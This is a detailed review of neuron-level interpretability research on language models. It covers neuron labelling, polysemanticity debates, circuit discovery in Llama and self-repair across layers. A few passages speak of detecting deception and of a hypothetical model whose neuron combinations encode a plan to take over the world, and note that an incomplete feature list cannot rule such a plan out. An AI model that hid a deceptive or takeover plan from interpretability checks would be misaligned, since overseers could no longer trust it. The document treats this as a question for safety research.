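Seven points in a plane still form a two-dimensional feature, so these results cast more doubt on whether the circle is continuous than on whether a second dimension is needed. Weekdays also have only seven values, and colours or temperatures might behave differently. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

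### Would a complete list of features be enough?

If a model computed only with features that people could understand, a long enough list of those features would describe the model. Elhage and colleagues think that being able to list every feature is a promising way to show that a model will never behave in certain harmful ways. Critics within the field accept that models store many features as directions, but argue that this doesn't make features the only unit of computation.

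One objection is that it is unclear which features belong on the list. A model that recognises three colours and three shapes could have six features, or nine if each combination counts separately. A tool with enough entries could learn all nine combinations and hide the simpler structure of six. In the extreme case, it could learn one entry for every example it has seen, which would make the list complete without explaining anything.

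Some entries might also make no sense on their own, like the counter that an ordinary program often uses to record how many times it has repeated a step. The counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a person can understand it only by understanding the procedure that uses it.

The most far-reaching objection is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it. The program stores its choice, but may not store any number that represents the reason. Similarly, an animal can behave as if it were trying to have as many descendants as possible when it only has many separate habits that together produce this behaviour. A language model might pursue a goal in the same way, and researchers looking for a "goal" feature would then find nothing.

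Defenders of features can reply that people needn't recognise every feature. Elhage and colleagues deliberately allow for unfamiliar ones, and their working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This answers the complaint about the counter, but it makes the view harder to test, because a model without a complete set of features may look exactly like a model whose features nobody understands. A clearly useful mechanism that doesn't work through directions would count against the view, though defenders could widen the definition, as Engels and colleagues do when they replace single directions with small groups of dimensions.

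Another reason to expect directions is that they are a natural format for anything a later layer has to use. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas most other codes need several. This doesn't show that everything the model does depends on directions.

The dispute matters more to someone who wants to rule problems out than to someone looking for a particular problem. Researchers can find a feature for deception with an incomplete list, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model cannot deceive. Elhage and colleagues add that even a complete list wouldn't be enough, because a model that understands the world needs to represent deception. Anyone claiming that a model is safe would have to state which calculations use the feature. The argument is still largely philosophical, and none of the experiments described so far settles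 it.

### What later layers do with an activation

An activation affects the output only through what the rest of the network does with it. If a neuron's output vector is close to zero, even a large activation has almost no effect. If the output vector raises the score of "yes" in one network and lowers it in another, the same activation has opposite effects.

In a toy model, Elhage and colleagues found an arrangement in which a person who looked only at one neuron and its output weights would misjudge its effect, because a second neuron sometimes cancels part of its output. The model had to calculate the absolute values |a| and |b|. In a simplified version, the first neuron takes the value ReLU(2a − b/2), and adds half of its activation to the estimate of |a| and twice its activation to the estimate of |b|. An activation of 0.5 can mean that a is 0.25 or that b is −1. If b is −1, the neuron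 is right to add 1 to the estimate of |b|. If a is 0.25, b is 0, so adding 1 is a mistake, and the second neuron cancels it.

In real language models, too, a clear pattern in the activations doesn't guarantee that the model can use it for a given task. GPT-2 has the circle of weekdays but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems. In Llama, clock times shift the activations slightly around the circle, but moving the state along the circle hardly affects the predicted hour.

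The effect of a change also depends on where in the network it occurs. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed rapidly between weekdays. At layer 28, close to the output, the same procedure gave a much smoother response. The distance between two states is thus a poor guide to how much the model's output will differ between them. Part of the unevenness comes from the scores of the weekday names, but when the researchers excluded these, the pattern weakened but remained.

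## What does a single neuron tell you?

The most direct way to find neurons with clear meanings is to feed text to a network and see when each neuron is active. Feucht and Bau (2024) count this among the early lines of interpretability research in *Neuron Interpretation*. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so a single neuron might act as a meaningful variable in later calculations. The first well-known successes came from recurrent networks.

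### Quotation marks, line lengths and sentiment

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux operating system's source code. They then coloured each character by the value of one cell, a unit of the network's hidden state. One cell switched on at an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell steadily until the line break, which helps a network predict when the line will end. Most cells showed no pattern a person could name.

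The line-length cell's middle and low values carry as much information as its high ones. Someone who looked only at the characters where the cell was most active would call it a detector for the start of a line, which is true but misses what the cell does.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, although the network was trained without sentiment labels. A simple cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.3 per cent of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, it produced favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively. The second experiment is more important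 because it shows that the network uses the unit. Neither experiment rules out that the unit also responds to other things, and tracking sentiment is unusually useful for a network trained only on reviews.

### Letting GPT-4 write the labels

At one minute per neuron, a person would need 5,120 hours to look at all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, gave the job to GPT-4. Their procedure has three steps:

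1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees some of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees only the description and some new excerpts, and predicts the activation at every token.
3. **Score.** A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.

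The table shows an invented example. The description is "words for rain and snow".

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 8 | 10 |
| turned | 0 | 0 |
| to | 1 | 0 |
| snow | 6 | 10 |
| overnight | 3 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.93, which is an excellent score, although the description gives no hint that the neuron also responds to "overnight".

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one per cent, scored 0.8 or more. At a threshold of 0.7, where the description accounts for roughly half of the variation, the share was 1.7 per cent. Most descriptions scored poorly, and so did descriptions written by people. A score can be low because the neuron responds to many things, because GPT-4 missed a clear pattern, or because GPT-4 found the pattern but simulated it badly.

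High scores have a weakness too, because they were measured on a mixture of random excerpts and the ones that activated the neuron most strongly. Including the strongest excerpts makes sense, because random ones can easily miss rare activations. If a neuron is strongly active at one token in 1,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have only a 27 per cent chance of containing such a token. But strong activations are much rarer in ordinary text than in this mixture, so a description can score well and still explain little of what the neuron does most of the time.

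Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on every text about the concept and on no others. The description "rain and snow" fails if the neuron is inactive on "snowfall" or active on "overnight". They also changed the neuron's value and checked whether this made the model behave as if the concept had changed. Even the descriptions that Bills and colleagues were most confident in had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no such effect.

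The second result doesn't necessarily mean the labels were wrong. Shilov and colleagues report that removing any one of Llama's six "an" neurons causes almost no damage, but removing several does cause damage. When neurons are this redundant, one can have a correct label and still fail a causal test when tested alone.

### When the label depends on the text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched each of several collections of text, including Wikipedia and books, for the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT, a Google language model. For the same unit, the top sentences from one collection often shared an obvious theme, while those from another shared a different one. A researcher who used only one collection would have confidently given the unit a meaning that didn't hold in another.

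This happens partly because each text collection covers only a narrow slice of English. A neuron that responds to the word "strike" would seem to detect labour disputes in the business pages and baseball in the sports pages. Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame the geometry of BERT's internal vectors. They studied individual entries of those vectors, and there was less reason to expect clear meanings from these than from MLP neurons. But narrow text collections are a problem for MLP neurons too.

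The words in a text don't always explain why a neuron is active. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons whose activity depends on a token's position in the text. Some are almost always on in certain ranges of positions and off in others. The excerpts that activate such a neuron most strongly would look like a random mixture, and anyone who didn't check the token positions might call the neuron polysemantic.

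Looking at a neuron's effect can also change its label. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) multiplies a neuron's output vector by the model's output matrix to calculate how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's logit. *Prediction neurons* raise the logits of a small set of related tokens and leave the others nearly unchanged. *Suppression neurons* lower the logits of such a set, but they are active far more often when the next token does belong to it. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year such as "1970". A person who saw only the excerpts that activate it most strongly would probably guess that it helps the model predict years. The calculation leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is most reliable for neurons near the end of the network.

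One label may also be too few for a neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had one AI system describe a neuron's strongest excerpts and another split the description into separate conditions, which a clustering program grouped into meanings. A further system then repeatedly revised the description of a meaning, using the scores as feedback. The procedure found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

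These counts depend heavily on the procedure. A system instructed to split descriptions into small conditions will find more meanings than one that looks for a common theme. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron's meanings include causation in context and the use of prepositions, which could easily belong together in phrases such as "because of". The revised descriptions had average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66 with the real activations, so they accounted for about 15 to 44 per cent of the variation, even though each had to cover only one meaning.

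### The cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers have misread much of the evidence for polysemantic neurons. He had helped to produce some of that evidence as a co-author of the 2023 labelling project and of *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on the neurons of InceptionV1, a Google model for recognising objects in photographs. *Zoom In* was optimistic about neurons in general and said that even some that had seemed inscrutable at first could be understood. But one InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cats and cars, and it became the textbook example of a neuron with unrelated meanings.

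Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not activate for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

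These extra cases make the new reading persuasive because "V shape" predicts a response to a pool table and "cats and cars" doesn't. But the essay originally denied that 4e:55 was a cat-and-car neuron at all. According to HeadTopics, a 30 October revision makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This more modest claim leaves open how much of the neuron's response to a cat comes from the shape rather than from anything else about the cat.

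### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's broader explanation for neurons of this kind is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training, then extends to related patterns, and from those to others. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay in his newsletter thezvi, gives its example of a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is natural, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would find no connection.

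Under superposition, by contrast, the features that share a neuron can be unrelated. Both accounts predict that some neurons will respond most strongly to excerpts with no words in common, so a researcher has to look for the intermediate steps to tell the accounts apart.

Cammarata describes a neuron for which this treatment seemed to fail. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. The strings were in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits in which "pro" becomes "cHJv". When he decoded them, he found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali suggested the same link. Like the direction for entropy, this neuron seemed arbitrary until the observer had the missing information. Such cases don't show how often this happens, because a few neurons chosen as good examples can't represent millions of others.

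Even if recursive generalization explains most apparent mixtures, superposition could still occur elsewhere. Polysemantic neurons alone can't show whether it does. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the success of tools that recover readable features can't show this either, because such tools can work without superposition. But it also reports that many features found by these tools have clearer meanings than individual neurons do.

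### What the 90 per cent refers to

The essay's main estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. Preliminary audits suggest that about 90 per cent of its neuron *poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range of activity, positive or negative. In a gated network such as Qwen or Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which can easily have either sign. If one text gives factors of 2 and 3, the activation is 6, and the neuron adds six times its output vector to the residual stream. If another text gives 2 and −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts six times that vector. The two texts may have nothing in common, so it makes sense to describe the poles separately.

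But counting poles makes the result look somewhat better than counting neurons. If 10 per cent of poles fail the test, between 10 and 20 per cent of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. A neuron with a clear positive meaning and a clear but unrelated negative one counts as two successes, though it would be polysemantic by the usual definition.

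Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Using modern AI tools, he estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The standard error for a sample that size is about two percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between 70 and 1.7 per cent. The figures differ because the projects counted different things, as the table shows.

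| Share | What it counts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per cent | Neurons of GPT-2 XL (2023) | GPT-4's description predicts activations with a score of at least 0.8 |
| 1.7 per cent | Neurons of GPT-2 XL (2023) | The same, with a score of at least 0.7 |
| About 70 per cent | Sample of 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL (2026) | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90 per cent | Neuron poles of Qwen3-32B (2026) | The pole has one main job, perhaps with small related offshoots |

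The earlier figures measure how well a written description predicts a neuron's activation at each token. The later ones are judgements about whether a neuron's meanings belong together. A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose it responds mainly to legal language, but strongly to some legal terms and hardly at all to others. "Legal language" is a fair name for it, but the activations simulated from that description will be wrong at many tokens. The tools have also improved since 2023, and the 90 per cent refers to a different and much larger model. Mowshowitz also warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable.

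An older result shows how much the share of neurons that people can interpret depends on the test. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of work at the AI company Anthropic, reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35 per cent of the MLP neurons in an ordinary model. The share rose to 60 per cent when the model used a different non-linear function, though this change may have hidden other features. The 35 per cent comes from a different model, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for GPT-2 XL, but it suggests that the old figure of 1.7 per cent understates the share of neurons that people could make some sense of.

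### Nanda's objections and other replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The objection has some force. The essay recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and gives the example of a neuron for the righteous feeling that comes when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A person with enough patience can usually think of something that connects two lists of texts. To check for this, one could mix excerpts from pairs of unrelated neurons and ask the same judges to find a common concept. If they often succeeded, the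 label "one main job" would reflect the judges' ability to find connections more than what the neurons do.

In defence, Cammarata argues that the way the network groups meanings should decide whether they belong together. He says the meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, and that polysemanticity often describes the observer's lack of a good explanation. A neuron does add a multiple of the same output vector whichever meaning activates it, but this is also true under superposition, where other neurons correct for the overlap. A shared output alone therefore can't show that the network treats the meanings as similar.

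Nanda also objects that explaining part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee that the explanation is complete. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but neither would reveal the plan. Nanda says researchers also have to explain how neurons connect.

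Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles remain unexplained, between 66,000 and 131,000 are still unaccounted for. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, there would still be about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons to consider, as well as larger combinations.

Cammarata expects the task to become easier as it proceeds, like a crossword, because each explanation narrows down what the neighbouring neurons can mean. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching for one concept such as deception, which may consist of many smaller parts. He calls the idea that this could be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". According to Hindustan Times, it is too early to say whether the approach will work for the millions of neurons in the largest models. The essay reports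 similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a technical companion paper.

Other reactions differed mainly over how much the essay changes. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes noticed that much of the excitement came from people at OpenAI outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 labelling project, were lukewarm. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball asks what would follow if Cammarata were right, but stresses that Cammarata could be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about the implications. Mowshowitz considers the essay an important update on how models work but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Steven Boykey Sidley,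 a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, advises waiting for peer review.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion, partly to pay for the next version of its "core product". This interest is a reason to want other groups to repeat the audits with their own definition of a main job, though it doesn't count against any particular measurement.

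Some recent work makes individual neurons look more useful than many researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as the features of sparse autoencoders, so an explanation that uses neurons needn't have more parts than one that uses those features. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a short list of neurons can still include ones that nobody understands.

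### From a name to a prediction

A description such as "words for rain and snow" names what excites a neuron. To calculate what the neuron contributes to the model, a researcher needs its value at every token of a new text, including the many tokens where the value is small. The 2023 project tried to predict these values and failed for most neurons, while sorting neurons by how many meanings they have doesn't involve predicting the values.

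Tigges and colleagues (2026) come closer. They studied which other neurons each neuron works with in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and used this to describe its role. According to Shilov and colleagues, the resulting descriptions are concise and can predict and simulate strong activations. This is better evidence than a plausible name, because a wrong description would lead to wrong predictions. But the finding is about strong activations, and a description that predicts those may not explain weaker ones.

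A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of these features closely follow a single neuron. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher at a random token where the feature is active than at a random token where it isn't. (For features that follow the negative end of a neuron, "higher" becomes "lower".) The median AUC was at least 0.977, where 0.5 would be chance.

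An AUC of 0.977 is good evidence that such features and neurons pick out similar tokens. But suppose that the feature is active at one token in 1,000 and that the neuron's activations follow a bell curve in each group, with equal spread. A threshold can then catch 92 per cent of the feature's tokens while wrongly flagging 8 per cent of the others. In 100,000 tokens, that means 92 correct detections and about 8,000 false ones. The feature's name would describe the neuron's strongest responses well but most of its moderate ones badly.

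Small activations may or may not matter to the output. One neuron in a layer of Llama might have an activation of 8 while 14,000 others have activations of 0.1. If their output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, the first neuron adds a vector of length 8 to the residual stream, and the others together add one of length 0.1 × √14,000, or about 12. Most of that combined vector might still have no effect on later layers. In the "an" example, the weak activations in the layers involved were mostly unnecessary. To find out whether the same is true for other predictions, a researcher would have to set the weak activations to zero and run the model again.

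## Do small groups of neurons explain what a model does?

A neuron's label can be correct even if the neuron has no effect on the output. To measure its effect, researchers change its value while the model is running. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with two sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
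2. Save the activations of one component, such as an attention head or a group of neurons.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activations with the saved ones.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. Ablation, by contrast, is meant only to remove information.

A group of neurons is *necessary* for a prediction if removing the group changes the prediction. It is *sufficient* if the prediction stays the same when everything else is removed. Suppose two neurons each raise the logit of "Paris" by 3, and the model predicts "Paris" if the total increase is at least 2. Each neuron is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the other raises the logit enough on its own. If the total increase must be at least 5, each neuron is necessary and neither is sufficient.

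To test whether a group of neurons is sufficient, researchers remove the other neurons in certain layers and leave the rest of the model running. They can't remove everything outside the group, because a model without attention or most of its layers can't predict anything useful. Any group they find is therefore sufficient only within those layers.

### Searching ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues looked for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They used ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last position of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

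a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most probable next token. The derivative is the rate at which the log probability of ŷ changes with h. The score, h times the derivative, estimates how much that log probability would fall if h went to zero. If h is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6, which corresponds to a drop in probability of about 45 per cent. This first-order estimate can be wrong for large changes, so it served only to find candidates.

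For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers and counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together. Neurons that often score highly will often coincide by chance, so the researchers connected two neurons only if the pair's count was at least eight standard deviations above the expected number. For example, if two neurons each appear on 1 per cent of ten million prompts, we would expect about 1,000 joint appearances by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,300 would be about 9.5 standard deviations above that, so the two neurons would be connected.

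The result is a *co-occurrence graph*, a network whose links join neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts. The paper used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into groups with strong internal links, which it calls communities. It ran the algorithm at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

They then tested the groups on new prompts. The table shows what they set to zero in the tested layers, and the minimum or maximum change allowed in the output.

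| Test | Neurons set to zero | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the model had been certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability fell to 50 per cent, and 0.2 means it fell to 82 per cent. The layer necessity test is needed because some predictions don't depend at all on the MLP neurons in the chosen layers, so any group would pass the sufficiency test for them. A group explains a prompt only if it passes all three tests in the same set of layers.

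### Six neurons for "an"

The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" pass these tests easily, with median divergences of 4.99 for necessity and 0.053 for sufficiency. These six and the four "always on" neurons make up only ten of the 86,016 neurons in their layers. The larger community containing the six passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in "an", so its function is also very specific.

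Removing everything except the four "always on" neurons gave a median of 3.15, so it did less damage than removing the six alone. Perhaps the other neurons in these layers favour words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts. They kept the "always on" neurons active and set the other neurons in these layers to zero.

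| Members of the group that stay active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has by far the largest effect on its own, but the group works almost as well without it. Shilov and colleagues describe the group as "redundant voting" because its members contribute unequally and can partly replace each other.

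Other groups are much more fragile. Seven neurons help the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt, such as "Delta" from the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How many predictions the groups explain

The search found thousands of groups. A group of nine neurons in nine layers helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". A group of 42 neurons helps with multiplication, and without it the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. A pair of neurons in layer 29 makes the word "fraction" less likely. Removing the pair raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74 in one prompt.

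Together, the groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. A single group explained at least four layers on 8.7 per cent of prompts, and at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. Groups of up to 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7 per cent of prompts.

Some of these successes would occur even with badly chosen groups. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which changed the groups' members but not their sizes or layers. The shuffled groups still explained 2.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real ones. One reason may be that a group can pass the tests because of a single critical neuron, like the one for copying, even if its other neurons are irrelevant.

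In the same experiment, a neuron's activation was a poor guide to its importance. Groups chosen by activation size alone explained 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. Groups chosen by the derivative alone explained 6.3 per cent.

A language model sorted the groups by function. Of the groups it classified, 42 per cent handled common phrases such as "each other", 20 per cent suppressed particular words, and only 4 per cent retrieved facts, copied or calculated. These labels may be inaccurate, but they suggest that the method is better at explaining how a model chooses its wording than how it reaches an answer.

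The explanation is partial even for the prompts that count as explained. If a group passes in four layers, the MLP blocks in the other 28 still run, as do all the attention heads and all the computation at earlier positions. The six "an" neurons can favour a word like "essential" over "crucial", but other parts of the model have to determine that the sentence needs a word with that meaning. So it would be wrong to say that researchers understand a tenth of what Llama does.

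The true figure could also be higher than 10.3 per cent. The search can miss a group if the prompts contain too few examples of its function, or if the scores fail to pick out its neurons. At each setting, the algorithm assigns every neuron to only one group, although a neuron may take part in several. The method also can't find groups that work across several token positions, because it covers only the last position. A better search might explain many more prompts, but some predictions may not depend on small groups of neurons.

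### Circuits for grammar and geography

Arora and colleagues started from a known task instead of a large collection of text. They looked for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Their work comes from Transluce and Stanford University, so it is also a useful check on the work of Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire.

The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, including harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb must agree with the nearer noun. For each pattern, Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. They replaced the remaining neurons' activations with averages instead of zeros.

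They measured how far the logit of the correct verb form exceeds that of the wrong one. Let m be this lead in the full model, m₀ the lead after ablating all the neurons, and m_C the lead with only the circuit intact. Then

faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

If the three leads are 5, 1 and 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. *Completeness* (unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores) uses the same formula, but with the circuit removed and everything else intact. Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency and completeness to necessity, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

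About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons. This test is less demanding than Shilov and colleagues' because it compares only two verb forms, while their KL divergence covers every possible next token. The scores are also averages, so a lead that is too large in one sentence can offset a lead that is too small in another.

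Earlier studies found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite activations as a few entries from a long list. Arora and colleagues trace most of this difference to the earlier studies' use of the MLP block's outputs, taken after the compressing step, as neurons. Using the activations before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the theory that there is a reason for features to line up with neurons but not with entries of the residual stream.

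Scoring neurons with integrated gradients left a smaller gap between neurons and SAE features. The gap closed with RelP, which treats the network's non-linear steps as linear when calculating the gradient. Neurons then gave circuits about as small and as faithful as SAE features did. The evidence comes mainly from tests of one kind of grammatical agreement.

They also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they turned down the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capitals of other states. Of these interventions, only changing the "state" cluster left the top answer the same.

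Across 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This is good evidence that the model finds the state first and then its capital. But the diagram leaves out 234 of the high-scoring neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

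In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "sufficient" in another sense. They hold a few units at fixed values, edit the prompt and check whether the output stays the same. On sentences from film reviews, holding an average of 1.5 units fixed kept Gemma-2-2B's output the same in 92 per cent of cases. Holding the five units with the highest attribution scores fixed did so in only 41 per cent, so a high score does not guarantee sufficiency in this sense.

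However, Yu and colleagues set each unit to 6.5 times the highest value they had recorded for it. The units also belong to a replacement model that imitates the original, not to the original itself. The experiment shows that a few units can force an output, which is useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't show that the model normally produces the output that way.

### When other layers compensate

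A component can also matter in normal use yet seem unimportant when removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. The *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement also removes whatever later layers would have used from the original output.

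Removing an attention layer can lower the top token's logit by less than the layer added, because later layers then behave differently. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Removing a middle layer that adds 2 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

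This self-repair occurs even though DeepMind trained the model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause, but there must be another. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that keep working without it.

In self-repair, other components change what they contribute after a neuron is removed, whereas in a redundant group the remaining neurons may already contribute enough without changing. Measuring only the final output doesn't distinguish self-repair from redundancy, so we don't know how much each protects the "an" prediction when one neuron is missing.

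Some compensation may be part of how these models normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

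When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution in Llama, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something in the same direction as what was removed, especially early in the network. They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this. They also caution that the response to removal may come from a separate mechanism.

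These results make a failed necessity test hard to interpret. A group of neurons that the model uses on every suitable prompt can fail the test if later layers replace most of its effect. A passed test is more informative, but some of the damage may come from the unusual state that zeroing the neurons creates. Shilov and colleagues' comparison with six random neurons partly controls for this.

### Patching along a direction

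Researchers often want to patch a single feature without replacing a whole component. If v is the feature's direction, with length 1, they change the activations only along v:

new state = state_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here p_A and p_B measure how far the states for prompts A and B point along v. The patch leaves the rest of state B unchanged. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can produce exactly the expected answer even when the model doesn't normally use v.

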